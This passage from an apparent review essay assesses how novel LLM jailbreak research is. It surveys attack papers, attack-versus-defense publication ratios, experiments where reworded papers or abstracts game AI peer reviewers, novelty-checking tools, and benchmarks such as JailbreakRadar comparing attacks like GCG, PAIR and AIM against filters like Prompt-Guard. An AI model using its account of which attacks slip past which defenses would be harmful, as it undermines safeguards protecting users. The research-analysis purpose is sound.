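Four of them look for better prompts. Jia and colleagues refined GCG and called the result I-GCG. Wang et al. (2025), in *Functional Homotopy*, broke the search into a series of increasingly hard problems and reported a 20–30% improvement over existing methods on models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3. Li et al. (2025), in *One Model Transfer to All*, introduced ArrAttack, which they say "significantly outperforms existing attack strategies" and also works on GPT-4 and Claude 3. *AutoDAN-Turbo* automatically discovers jailbreak strategies,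 which people had previously designed by hand.

The other three papers make broader claims. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie et al., 2025) traces jailbreaks to flaws in the reward used in safety training and builds an attack on that idea. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko et al., 2025) finds that leading models have different weak points, some of them from features of their developer interfaces. *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang et al., 2024) shows that changing how an open model generates text can undo its safety training, and proposes a training method that reduces the problem.

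The table places each paper on the five-step scale according to how its abstract presents it, with a judgment on whether the paper would meet Rando's bar.

| Paper | Year | Step | Would it meet Rando's bar? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jia and colleagues | 2025 | 5, or 3 at most | No, it refines GCG |
| Wang et al. | 2025 | 3 | Probably not, it improves the search |
| Li et al. | 2025 | 3 | Doubtful, though it aims for prompts that survive defenses |
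| *AutoDAN-Turbo* | 2025 | 3 | Doubtful, unless the strategies it finds exploit new weaknesses |
| Andriushchenko et al. | 2025 | 4 | Probably, because it targets models with strong safety training |
| Xie et al. | 2025 | 1 for the explanation, 3 for the attack | Probably, because of the explanation |
| Huang et al. | 2024 | 2 | Probably |

The I-GCG paper is the clearest sign that ICLR accepts openly incremental attacks. Accepting them isn't necessarily a mistake, because ICLR asks reviewers whether a paper adds new knowledge, and a reliable way to improve a standard attack is new knowledge even if it reveals no new weakness. Rando's standard is stricter, but it is one researcher's proposal, not a conference rule. An acceptance also doesn't show what reviewers objected to or how many similar papers they rejected.

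Acceptance also does not mean that a paper's comparisons were fair. Huang et al. introduced Generation Exploitation, which had far more tries per request than GCG in a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues later criticized. A reviewer could have found this difference by asking how many responses each method generated.

ICLR chose its 2025 papers before Rando's post appeared on the blog track, so those choices can't be used to judge its influence. There is little sign that the post slowed the publication of attack papers. Iyer and colleagues' collection has more papers with attacks from the first hundred days of 2026 than from the second half of 2025. But the collection also covers other kinds of attack, and the number of jailbreak papers might have grown even faster without the post.

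### Replies to Rando

Rando's post had circulated before ICLR published it, and he added three objections from colleagues, with his answers.

Some colleagues argued that researchers are bad judges of their own impact, so reviewers should help enforce higher standards. Rando agrees that people tend to believe theirs is the paper worth writing, but still thinks that posts like his encourage reflection. He also suggests asking outside colleagues about a project while it is still an idea. This seems a better remedy than relying on reviewers, who see the work only after researchers have spent months on it. A rejected paper can still go to another conference or be cited as a preprint.

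Others argued that incremental work has value because it brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to breakthroughs. Rando largely accepts this, but would prefer people to work on problems where their effort makes more difference. The disagreement is mainly about what newcomers would otherwise do. A modest variant of GCG may be a good first project for a student who would otherwise leave AI security, but probably not for one who would otherwise study an untested kind of system. Either student could learn from building a variant without claiming it as a new attack.

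The remaining objection is that systems are getting harder to jailbreak in practice. Rando agrees, but credits most of the progress to the complex, closed systems that companies build around their models. He warns that every system still breaks in some way, and that secrecy makes it harder for scientists to tell whether they understand the underlying problem any better.

Later events support both sides. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, asked in June whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the kind of attack the GCG paper introduced. He pointed to its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter harmful requests and answers, and noted that Anthropic still reported no "universal jailbreak", one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, of its Claude Mythos model. Anthropic described a jailbreak that had prompted a response from the US government as only potentially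 "narrow" and "non-universal".

That is a much better record than commercial models had in 2023, but the assessment comes from the developer. Filters also fit Rando's description of progress, because they can make a product safer while leaving the model inside it as easy to jailbreak as before. Success against an open model on its own is therefore weaker evidence about commercial products than it once was.

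### Attack papers and defense papers

Rando advises on which attacks are worth publishing, while Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the whole field rewards attacks too much. Zhang collected the reference lists of 16 systematization papers on AI security and privacy and labeled each cited paper as an attack, a defense or neither, classifying papers that contained both by their main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attack papers per defense paper.

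The ratio depends heavily on where the papers appeared, as the table shows.

| Venue | Attack papers per defense paper |
| --- | --- |
| Security venues together | 2.10 |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| AI venues together | 1.12 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| AAAI | 0.71 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |
| ICCV (computer vision) | 10.00 |
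| ECCV (computer vision) | 17.00 |

In the table, attack papers outnumber defense papers at security venues, while defense papers slightly outnumber attack papers at general AI conferences. These figures don't show what reviewers prefer, because they cover papers that survey authors cited, not papers that researchers submitted. If a conference receives 200 attack papers and 100 defense papers and accepts a quarter of each, it will publish twice as many attacks as defenses even though its reviewers have no preference. Zhang reads the security figures as a sign of a publication norm that favors attacks, but acknowledges that survey authors add a preference of their own by choosing which papers to cite.

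The ratio of attack papers to defense papers depends heavily on which surveys are included. Counting duplicates, the 16 surveys cite 787 attacks and 563 defenses, or 1.40 attacks per defense. If only the survey on attacks that need no access to a model's internals is left out, which cites 172 attacks and 5 defenses, the ratio falls to 1.10. If only the survey on methods that mathematically guarantee a model's robustness is left out, which cites 19 attacks and 162 defenses, the ratio rises to 1.92.

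Zhang also counted the attack and defense papers in a second set of surveys and reported an average of 2.15 attacks per defense. This figure averages the surveys' separate ratios, which gives extra weight to the most lopsided ones. Adding up the papers from every survey that has both counts gives about 1.45 attacks per defense.

The three surveys in the second set that are specifically about jailbreaking cite 53 attacks and 30 defenses, 41 attacks and 8 defenses, and 25 attacks and 31 defenses. Their ratios of attacks to defenses range from 0.8 to 5.1 for roughly the same subject, so they probably reflect each survey's intended scope more than the balance of jailbreak research. One of the original 16, on filters and other safeguards against jailbreaks, cites 58 defenses and 35 attacks, as expected from its topic.

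Zhang's figures over time don't settle the question for jailbreaks either, because they mainly describe older research, such as attacks on image classifiers. The gap between attacks and defenses opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It appears to narrow after 2022, but Zhang warns that surveys take time to write and so cite too few recent papers.

### Why an attack can more easily look new

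Zhang's explanation for the imbalance doesn't depend on the exact ratios. An attack paper only has to show that a method works on some model under some conditions. A defense paper implicitly claims that its method will hold up against any attack, including adaptive attacks designed specifically to get around it, so a single failure can refute the claim. The defense also has to keep the model useful and affordable to run.

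The difference makes novelty easier to establish for attacks than for defenses. According to Zhang, an attack paper can establish a contribution by finding a new way in, applying a known technique to a new target, or showing a failure under conditions nobody had tested. Each new model or interface adds targets and therefore possible "firsts", such as PAIR's claim about Gemini-Pro. A defense can also be the first on a new model, but its authors still have to show that it resists attacks that others will invent later.

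Other incentives have the same effect. A university group can demonstrate a weakness in a laboratory, while a working defense may require changes to a company's production system. Companies also have little reason to publish their defenses in detail. An attack can keep its prestige after developers fix the flaw, because it showed something about how models fail, whereas a broken defense looks like a mistake.

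This reasoning is persuasive, but Zhang supports it mostly with remarks from the surveys, not with data on how reviewers treated the two kinds of paper. It also doesn't explain why NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR don't lean toward attacks, as they should if novelty were easier to establish for attacks. Zhang suggests that different communities have different norms. Another possibility is that many defenses are new training methods, which general machine learning conferences have long accepted.

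Zhang considers the objection that many attack papers may be what the field needs, because it has to know how systems fail before it can protect them. This was a good defense of jailbreak papers in 2023, when GCG and *Jailbroken* described failures that safety training had not dealt with, but it is weaker for the many later variants, which mostly explore kinds of failure that others have already described. Another objection is that good ideas for defenses already exist and the hard part is turning them into working products. Zhang partly accepts this, but answers that defenses companies keep private don't add to shared knowledge.

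Rando and Zhang both doubt the value of another variant of a familiar attack, but they view defenses differently. Zhang believes that few defenses can meet the field's standard, and that this discourages people from working on them. Rando wants to keep that standard high and points researchers to the lessons of computer vision, where, as Zhang also notes, defenses often struggled to earn lasting credibility. Accepting weaker defenses would increase a conference's share of defense papers but might repeat that history. Asking more of attack papers would address both concerns, and Rando's criteria are one attempt to do that. Zhang doesn't propose specific incentives.

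## Does stronger novelty wording earn better reviews?

If authors can easily call an attack new, it matters whether reviewers reward the claim. Published reviews can't show this, because papers with bolder claims may be better papers. A cleaner test is to change only a paper's wording and compare the scores. Four such experiments appeared in 2026, all on AI reviewers, which are language models that read a paper and score it under a conference's instructions.

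### Assertive and cautious versions of the same paper

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, took 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human scores. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite every paper to vary six aspects of its rhetoric, once in each direction. For example, one rewrite made the novelty claims more assertive and another made them more cautious. Five AI reviewers scored each version on ICLR's ten-point scale. The table shows the average change from the score the same reviewer gave the original.

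| What the rewrite changed | Bolder or more elaborate version | More restrained or plainer version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims to novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Emphasis on favorable comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Vocabulary and sentence structure | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Cautious novelty wording lowered review scores about twice as much as assertive wording raised them. Scores of 6 or more, which count as leaning toward acceptance, were 12 percentage points more common for the assertive versions than for the cautious ones. Emphasizing favorable comparisons made a similar difference of 13 points.

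The reviewers responded differently to the rewrites. Averaged over both rewriting models and both sets of review instructions, GPT-5 mini added about 0.40 points for assertive novelty wording and subtracted about 0.39 for cautious wording, while GPT-5.5 added about 0.10 and subtracted about 0.07. Claude Sonnet 5 scored rewritten papers about 0.2 points lower on average across all twelve kinds of rewrite.

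In half of the tests, the researchers told the AI reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the gap between assertive and cautious novelty wording didn't narrow. It was 0.61 points, compared with 0.47 under the standard instructions.

The rewriting models had instructions to preserve the findings, but they could also change captions, tables and the way a paper presented its numbers, so some versions may differ in more than tone.

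Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, tested how much repeated revision could improve a paper's AI reviews. Their system collected AI reviews of more than 500 recent preprints, edited each paper's presentation in response and kept the edits that improved the reviews. It left the methods, experiments, figures and numbers unchanged. After at most eight rounds, scores had risen by an average of 1.21 points out of ten, and 75% of papers had gained at least one point. The average gain was 1.47 with Claude Sonnet 4, 1.24 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 with GPT-5 mini.

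Repositioning the related work was among the most effective edits. The system kept the results of 49% of the rounds that included it, compared with 31% of all rounds and 28% of those that polished sentences. Most rounds combined several edits, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each one. Still, authors use the related-work section to explain why a variant of an earlier method counts as new, and AI reviewers seem to take that explanation largely on trust.

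One paper in the experiment rose from a score of 3 to 6 after edits to its wording, with the same two datasets and five methods. The AI reviewer had first written that the paper "addresses a genuine gap". After the edits, it called the work "the first" of its kind, which Yang and colleagues describe as parroting the paper's own language. But papers with concrete gaps in their experiments tended to level off at 5.0 to 5.5.

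### Changing only the abstract

Rewording an abstract can be enough to change an AI reviewer's score, even though the abstract makes up only about 3.5% of a typical conference paper. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with 80 rejected papers, half of them human-written ICLR 2025 submissions and half AI-generated submissions to a conference for such work. They tried paraphrasing the abstract, rewriting it from a summary of the paper, and overclaiming. For each strategy, they ran five rounds and kept the version with the best AI scores.

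They counted a success only if the average of eight reviews rose and the rise was statistically significant. The best of the three strategies succeeded on about 38% of papers. Among the successes, the average gain was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. These averages exclude the failures, so the typical gain was smaller. Because each paper had three chances to pass the test, up to 15% could have passed by luck.

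The experiment is weaker evidence about novelty claims than it first appears. Rewriting worked better than overclaiming, and the rewriting instructions told the model to avoid hype and "vague novelty language". Even the overclaiming instructions included a call for measured confidence and a warning against unsupported claims to be first. Wording clearly affected the AI reviewers, but bolder claims weren't the best way to influence them.

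*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) used a larger sample of 640 arXiv manuscripts, 128 for each of five 2025 conferences that had not accepted them. The method paraphrased each abstract over 32 rounds, using earlier scores as a guide. Under ICLR's instructions, the originals averaged 4.2 out of ten. Generating the same number of paraphrases without guidance raised the average to 4.6, and the guided search raised it to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on the paraphrasing model. Three annotators who checked 64 abstracts found that the guided versions kept the original meaning about as well as ordinary paraphrases did.

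Most of the gain therefore came from a search that needed about 2,000 AI reviews per paper, a much more elaborate process than adding the word "novel". Kaneko also tried rewriting abstracts with the jailbreak attack PAIR, but this often changed their meaning.

### Novelty phrases in 99,245 articles

*Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) summarizes these experiments and adds a much larger study of ordinary abstracts. The study used 99,245 journal articles that universities submitted to the Research Excellence Framework (REF) 2021, the UK's national assessment of research. ChatGPT scored each article on the REF's four-star scale from its title and abstract alone.

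Kousha and Thelwall had a language model screen 30,303 common three-word phrases for claims to novelty. It picked out 810, and the two researchers independently agreed on 282, such as "the first attempt" and "an innovative approach". At least one of these 282 phrases appeared in 17.5% of abstracts. Those abstracts scored higher than the rest in all four of the REF's broad subject groups. The gap ranged from 0.080 points in health and life sciences to 0.106 in the social sciences.

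This is a correlation, because nobody changed the wording of the abstracts to see whether the scores changed. People who do original work have good reason to call it original, so the phrases may be more common in papers that deserve higher scores. Long abstracts have more room for such phrases and may also score higher for other reasons.

In health and life sciences, the score difference was 0.116 for originality, 0.023 for significance and 0.002 for rigor. Originality showed the largest difference in the other three groups too. If the phrases merely marked better or more polished papers, all three scores should have risen together. The difference therefore has something to do with novelty, but it could come from either the words or the research. ChatGPT saw only the title and abstract, so it had little means of checking whether a "first" was true.

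Expert scores for each article could have distinguished between these explanations, but the REF deleted them, so Kousha and Thelwall used each department's average score instead. Relative to that average, ChatGPT ranked articles with novelty phrases higher than articles without them in 33 of 34 subjects. But an unusually original article would also outrank its department's average, so the result would look much the same if ChatGPT had judged every article correctly.

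### Human reviewers, and AI reviews at conferences

These findings may not carry over to human reviewers. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that human reviewers would judge the original and reworded papers about equally, but they didn't test this. Kaneko compared AI scores with the scores human reviewers had given ICLR submissions. The AI scores were 0.4 points lower than the human scores for the original manuscripts and clearly higher after the guided search. The human reviewers had seen only the originals, so their reaction to the new abstracts is unknown.

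There is some evidence that people and models treat novelty differently. Kousha and Thelwall cite a study by Machado (2026) of 139 research proposals submitted to the Austrian Science Fund. Proposals that human reviewers rated more novel were more likely to win funding from people, but ChatGPT did not favor them when choosing between pairs of proposals. A model may therefore respond to claims of novelty while missing the novelty that experts see. The study was small and covered proposals, not papers, so it is only suggestive.

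How much AI reviewers' habits matter depends on how often conferences rely on them. As of June 2026, according to Li, Zhang and colleagues, policies differed widely:

- AAAI 2026 included an official AI-generated review in its first stage.
- ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it.
- ICML 2026 let authors and reviewers choose between a ban and limited use, and matched them accordingly.
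- CVPR 2026 banned reviewers from using language models to write reviews.

It is harder to establish how much reviewers actually use AI. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had fully generated 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews and that people had written 43% without AI, with the rest in between. Such software makes mistakes, and some reviewers may have formed their own opinion and used AI only to write it up.

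If those 21% were spread at random, a paper with four reviews would have about a 61% chance of receiving at least one. But even if one AI reviewer responded as in the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, switching from cautious to assertive novelty wording would raise the average of the four scores by only about 0.14 points. That could matter for a borderline paper but rarely for any other.

### What follows for jailbreak papers

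None of these studies reports separate results for jailbreak papers. Many of the papers in the experiments came from conferences that publish jailbreak research, so the effect probably has the same direction for jailbreak papers. An AI reviewer would probably score "the first attack of its kind" a little above a candid "variant of GCG". A flattering comparison with earlier attacks might help at least as much, which would give authors another reason to choose weak baselines.

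The size of the effect is harder to guess because AI models may refuse to discuss some of the material in jailbreak papers. Li, Wang and colleagues report that some of their planned AI reviews failed, apparently because the papers' topics triggered the models' safeguards. If this happens often with jailbreak papers, fewer of them will receive a usable AI review.

### Could software catch a renamed attack?

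Automated novelty checks compare a paper's claims with earlier papers, whereas an AI reviewer that repeats the claims does little to check them. *OpenNovelty* (2026) extracts a submission's contributions, searches for related work and gives evidence for each judgment. Its developers have published reports on more than 500 highly rated ICLR 2026 submissions, and their preliminary analysis suggests that it can find closely related earlier work that authors missed. Outsiders can read the reports but have had trouble rerunning the system. *MemoNoveltyAgent* (2026), which presents a rival tool, notes that the published code depends on a private service.

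*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* provides the best test of whether such software could recognize an old idea under a new name. It introduces a checker called ClaimNov. For each claim about a proposal's problem, method, resources or results, ClaimNov finds the closest earlier claims of the same type and rates how fully each one covers the new claim. A stronger model then uses the ratings to judge novelty.

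The researchers had a language model disguise 95 published papers as 380 new proposals, at four levels of difficulty. The easiest level changed only the voice. The third left the method unnamed, gave it a new motivation and reordered the contributions, and the hardest started from a different theory. Each check compared a proposal with about 20 earlier papers, including the original. The researchers also tested 400 proposals that a good check should accept, because their ideas were new at the time and later papers established them.

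| Check | Disguised papers caught, of 380 | Rejected after removal of the original, of 380 | New ideas wrongly rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| A check modeled on OpenNovelty | 379 | 38 | 11.5% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| Si et al. | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

The first column is misleading on its own, because a check can catch every copy by rejecting nearly everything. ClaimNov and CoI-Agent did well on all three measures. ClaimNov also named the correct original for 366 of the 367 papers it caught, although the model that made ClaimNov's final decisions was the same one that disguised the papers.

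A method that copied PAIR under a new name and story would resemble the third level of disguise, so ClaimNov would probably catch it if the PAIR paper were among the 20 papers. The test hardly measured whether a check can find the right 20, which is difficult among hundreds of similar attacks. No search of published papers would find an original that exists only as a forum post.

Most jailbreak variants also add something to the attack they borrow from. The researchers imitated this by inserting one earlier paper's contribution into each of 100 new proposals. ClaimNov correctly accepted 91, but it ranked the borrowed paper first for only 25, while a simple keyword search ranked it first for 74. The keyword search might do worse on a renamed attack, since it depends on shared vocabulary.

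After finding the earlier paper, someone still has to correct the new paper's claims. Du and colleagues tested how well a language model could do this with 240 AI-written research proposals that claimed too much. Given the relevant earlier paper, the model fixed 39.1% of the proposals when it revised them directly. It fixed 72.2% when it first checked each claim against the earlier paper and then checked whatever the proposal still presented as new.

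## Did later surveys and benchmarks correct the record?

Reviewers and novelty checkers judge one paper at a time, so readers mostly have to rely on surveys and benchmarks to learn which of several hundred named attacks repeat older ones. A survey writer can list a named attack as a separate item, which corrects nothing. With progressively more work, the writer can instead group it with similar attacks, trace it to an earlier attack, or retest it under common conditions.

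### From listing to retesting

The GitHub reading list *awesome llm security* gives each paper's title and date, and sometimes its venue, without grouping the papers by how the attacks work. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) also has an overview table of named methods, although it sorts them into a taxonomy too. A plain list helps people find papers, but it gives GCG and a minor refinement of GCG equal prominence.

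*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies attacks by the weakness they exploit. It uses the two weaknesses from *Jailbroken*, adds a general lack of robustness, and has a "mixed" class for attacks that combine them. This corrects the record indirectly, because a reader can see when an attack with an unfamiliar name exploits a known weakness. But the classes are so broad that two attacks in the same class may have little else in common.

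In *AutoJailbreak*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) examined more than 28 attacks and drew graphs showing which step of an earlier method each later one changes. TAP, for example, works much like PAIR but discards unpromising prompts early. Lu, Yan and colleagues write that many studies "only apply minor variations" to a shared framework, such as different settings. They left these variations out of the graphs as trivial and did not name the studies. The arrows in the graphs point from weaker components to stronger ones, not from earlier papers to later ones, so the graphs don't show who came first.

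Retesting is rarer. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, compared their work with 26 earlier surveys, toolkits and benchmarks. None of the 12 surveys had run an experiment, so they relied on results reported elsewhere. Hong and colleagues collected 272 papers and ran 20 attacks on 11 models, using the same 100 requests throughout. Leaving out a single method could reverse which category of attack appeared more effective. A low score could also mean that the model had failed to follow a disguised request, not that it was safer.

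The settings of the older attack also matter. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) criticizes new papers for often using only one configuration of an existing attack as a comparison. It proposes reporting the gap between an attack's best and average success rates across configurations, and the share of requests that at least one configuration breaks. This would also help readers judge novelty, because if a newly named attack scores within the range its predecessor covers just by changing settings, the name may stand for little more than a setting. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number of attempts each got and how those attempts were arranged.

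### Seventeen attacks under common conditions

*JailbreakRadar*, by Chu and colleagues, both classifies attacks and retests them. They chose 17 attacks that had public code and either came from leading venues or were highly cited. In December 2024 the attacks' citation counts ranged from 20 to 916, averaging about 255. The study therefore covers well-known attacks and leaves out the obscure variants, where repetition may be most common.

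Their taxonomy first separates attacks by whether they change the forbidden question. Generation Exploitation doesn't; it only changes how the model generates text. They sort the other 16 into five categories by how the changed prompt was produced. It may be written by people, disguised by obfuscation, evolved by a heuristic search such as a genetic algorithm, guided by feedback from the model, or generated by a specially trained model.

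Chu and colleagues wrote or selected 160 forbidden questions, ten for each of 16 categories based on five companies' usage policies. They tested nine models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and three versions of Llama, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers. They allowed most attacks that revise their prompts up to 50 revisions per question, and gave the gradient-based attacks GCG and COLD 500 smaller steps.

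The researchers then added eight defenses. One reminds the model to respond responsibly, and another is OpenAI's moderation filter. A perplexity filter looks for improbable text, and a method called erase-and-check deletes parts of a prompt and inspects what remains. Three more are versions of Llama Guard, a language model that screens for unsafe content. The last is Prompt-Guard, a small classifier trained on a large collection of attacks.

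The table gives average success rates without a defense, with Prompt-Guard alone, and with all eight defenses together. The researchers tested some attacks only on the five models they could run themselves with full access.

| Category | Attack | Built on a handwritten jailbreak? | Models | No defense | Prompt-Guard | All eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-made | AIM | Yes | 9 | 62% | 0% | 0% |
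| Human-made | Two "developer mode" prompts | Yes | 9 | 43% each | 0% | 0% |
| Obfuscation | Base64 | No | 9 | 16% | 16% | 2% |
| Obfuscation | Combination | No | 9 | 28% | 28% | 6% |
| Obfuscation | Zulu | No | 9 | 30% | 29% | 4% |
| Obfuscation | DrAttack | No | 9 | 63% | 57% | 36% |
| Heuristic search | AutoDAN | Yes | 5 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Heuristic search | GPTFuzz | Yes | 9 | 58% | 1% | 0% |
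| Heuristic search | LAA, by Andriushchenko et al. | Yes | 9 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Feedback | GCG | No | 5 | 57% | 12% | 2% |
| Feedback | COLD | No | 5 | 45% | 39% | 17% |
| Feedback | PAIR | No | 9 | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| Feedback | TAP | No | 9 | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| Fine-tuning | MasterKey | Yes | 9 | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | AdvPrompter | No | 5 | 34% | 29% | 4% |
| Generation settings | Generation Exploitation | No | 5 | 68% | Not tested | Not tested |

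The averages in the "no defense" column are hard to compare. TAP's is eight points higher than GCG's, but on the five models that both attacked, each averages 57%. Generation Exploitation got 50 responses per question and counted a success if any of them was harmful, while the other attacks got one response per prompt. Plain questions, with no attack, succeeded 42% of the time overall and 39% on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, where the average attack succeeded less often.

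The scores also go out of date quickly. The researchers repeated the tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks for seven months in 2024. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 that February, every attack except PAIR became less effective.

### What the defenses blocked

Handwritten jailbreaks, and the automated attacks that start from them, often had high success rates but were easy to block. Prompt-Guard alone cut the success rates of all seven such attacks to 1% or less, including LAA, the strongest attack in the study. Chu and colleagues explain that prompts derived from a small set of originals resemble one another and look unlike ordinary requests. DrAttack, TAP, COLD and PAIR, the only four attacks that kept success rates above 15% against all eight defenses, don't start from handwritten jailbreaks.

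One classifier stopped AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and LAA, along with the public prompts that such attacks build on, which suggests that the three are less novel than their different names and search methods imply. Chu and colleagues hope their results will help the community "avoid incremental work", for instance by giving heuristic attacks lower priority. They want researchers to focus on attacks that need no handwritten starting point instead of modifying known prompts.

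An attack that is easy to block may still be original, though. Prompt-Guard detects suspicious text but doesn't fix the weakness in the model behind it, and LAA still succeeded on every question against an undefended DeepSeek-V3. Chu and colleagues also appear to have passed finished prompts through the filters, so their results give little evidence about an attacker who revises prompts until they get past Prompt-Guard.

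Their categories can also group attacks that exploit different weaknesses. GCG and PAIR are both "feedback-based", but GCG produces gibberish and PAIR produces readable, persuasive prompts. Prompt-Guard cut GCG's success rate by 45 points and PAIR's by only eight, so a defender who treated the two as one family would be misled.

### Forty-four schemes on one axis

Surveys disagree about how to classify attacks partly because they sort them by different criteria, such as the attacker's goal, the access required or the search method. In *PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tried to make earlier schemes comparable by examining 44 taxonomies, standards and sets of labels on a single criterion, how the attacker constructs the text.

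Their subject is prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. A jailbreak instead targets the model's safety training. An attack can be both, but making a shop's chatbot recommend a competitor is only an injection, while a role-play request sent to a model outside any application can be just a jailbreak.

Damianakis and Psounis describe six ways to construct an injection. An attacker can manipulate the instruction itself, fake its source, obscure the text, give a reason to comply, change the imagined situation, or dictate the form of the answer. The 44 schemes contain 1,488 categories, of which 779 fit at least one of the six classes. The other 709 concern something else, such as how the text reaches the model. No category required a seventh class, which is decent evidence that the six are broad enough, but the researchers did the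 mapping themselves, and almost anything can fit a broad class.

They also had a language model label 8,663 attack texts. On a sample of 300, its labels closely matched those of Damianakis. Among the 4,663 texts from benchmarks, 77% used only one or two classes and none used more than five. They conclude that attacks usually combine several techniques drawn from a few mechanisms.

The 77% share of texts using one or two classes partly reflects how the collection was built and labeled. Nearly every text falls into the instruction class, because every injection gives an instruction, so "two classes" usually means that class plus one other. One benchmark also supplies 2,000 of the texts by repeating 400 tool names in a few different wrappers. Without it, the share falls to roughly 60%, so the conclusion still holds but is less striking. In a competition where people attacked a defended assistant,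 69% of sampled texts used obfuscation, compared with 5% in the benchmarks.

These percentages don't apply to jailbreaks, because Damianakis and Psounis left out dedicated jailbreak benchmarks. The classes apply better, since at least 18 of the 29 schemes in their main comparison cover jailbreaks, and several constructions in *PIAtlas*, such as personas, began in jailbreak research.

They write that the constructions "most often proposed as new" all fit the existing classes. They classify many-shot jailbreaking as fabricated conversation, and attacks that escalate over several turns as a known persuasion technique. They treat GCG as a search method and classify the strings it finds as obfuscation. This is fair if the question is how the text works, but it gives no credit for a better way of finding the text, which is all that many jailbreak papers offer.

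Their rules for adding a seventh class are more widely useful. A candidate must work through a mechanism that no existing class covers, not be describable as a technique within an existing class, appear in at least three independent sources, and require a different kind of defense. Jailbreak researchers could apply these rules to any claim of a new attack family, except for the three-source requirement, which no attack could meet when first published.

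### Nobody names a false first

Lu and colleagues, Chu and colleagues, and Damianakis and Psounis all suggest that much of the literature is less new than it looks, but none of them identifies a paper that wrongly claims to be first. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) notes that AI jailbreaking, unlike phone jailbreaking, has no single, well-documented "first" event. That remark concerns the field's origins and does not dispute any paper's claim to be first.

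Survey writers have little reason to dispute claims to be first. They can classify an attack from its description, but to challenge its priority they would have to compare dates, revisions and definitions, and then criticize colleagues by name. A reader can still infer from a good taxonomy that Mousetrap, for example, uses known disguises, but has to make those comparisons alone.

Researchers who classify the literature also claim to be first. Chu and colleagues removed "first" from their abstract when they renamed the paper, but the introduction still describes their assessment as "the first covering multiple attack types". Damianakis and Psounis believe theirs is the first taxonomy to derive a single axis of construction that also meets several other conditions. They support this narrow claim unusually well by naming the closest earlier schemes, explaining what each lacks, and publishing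 their comparison so that others can check it.

### How names and descriptions survive

Some surveys and lists make the problem worse by repeating what authors wrote. The maintainer of the *Awesome-Jailbreak-on-LLMs* reading list calls its contents "novel", which applies the word to every paper on the list, whatever the paper contributed. A copy of the list on GitHub repeats the description, as does Context Awesome, a directory of such lists, which showed the original with about 1,400 stars in mid-2026.

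In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu and colleagues write that "there are now over 200 jailbreak attacks" and cite two curated lists. The figure is almost certainly a count of papers, though a reader would take it for a count of different attacks. A mid-2024 copy of one of the lists, *Awesome LM SSP* (2024), has 167 papers under jailbreaks, out of 831 entries in total. The form for suggesting an entry has no field for the earlier attack a paper builds on.

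Later papers also repeat the original papers' descriptions of their methods. Chu and colleagues write that AutoDAN generates "stealthy" prompts, a word from the subtitle of the original paper, but their own results only partly support it. The prompts got past the perplexity filter with no loss of success, which is what AutoDAN's inventors had in mind, but Prompt-Guard stopped them completely.

Chu and colleagues list a score for MasterKey in their main table, but they did not test the original attack, which trains a language model to write jailbreaks. They could not get the code, despite their rule about public code, so they had GPT-4 rewrite the handwritten prompt AIM using a template from the MasterKey paper. The result scored 56%, similar to AIM's 62%, and both work well on Vicuna and hardly at all on Llama 3. The researchers disclose the substitution in an appendix, but anyone who copies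 the main table will credit MasterKey with a result that mostly belongs to AIM.

### A benchmark that keeps its attacks secret

Anyone can check the MasterKey row because Chu and colleagues published their methods in detail. Outsiders can check much less of *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which comes from an industry and academic consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks. The researchers applied twelve published attacks to eight open models and reported results for eleven of the attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack.

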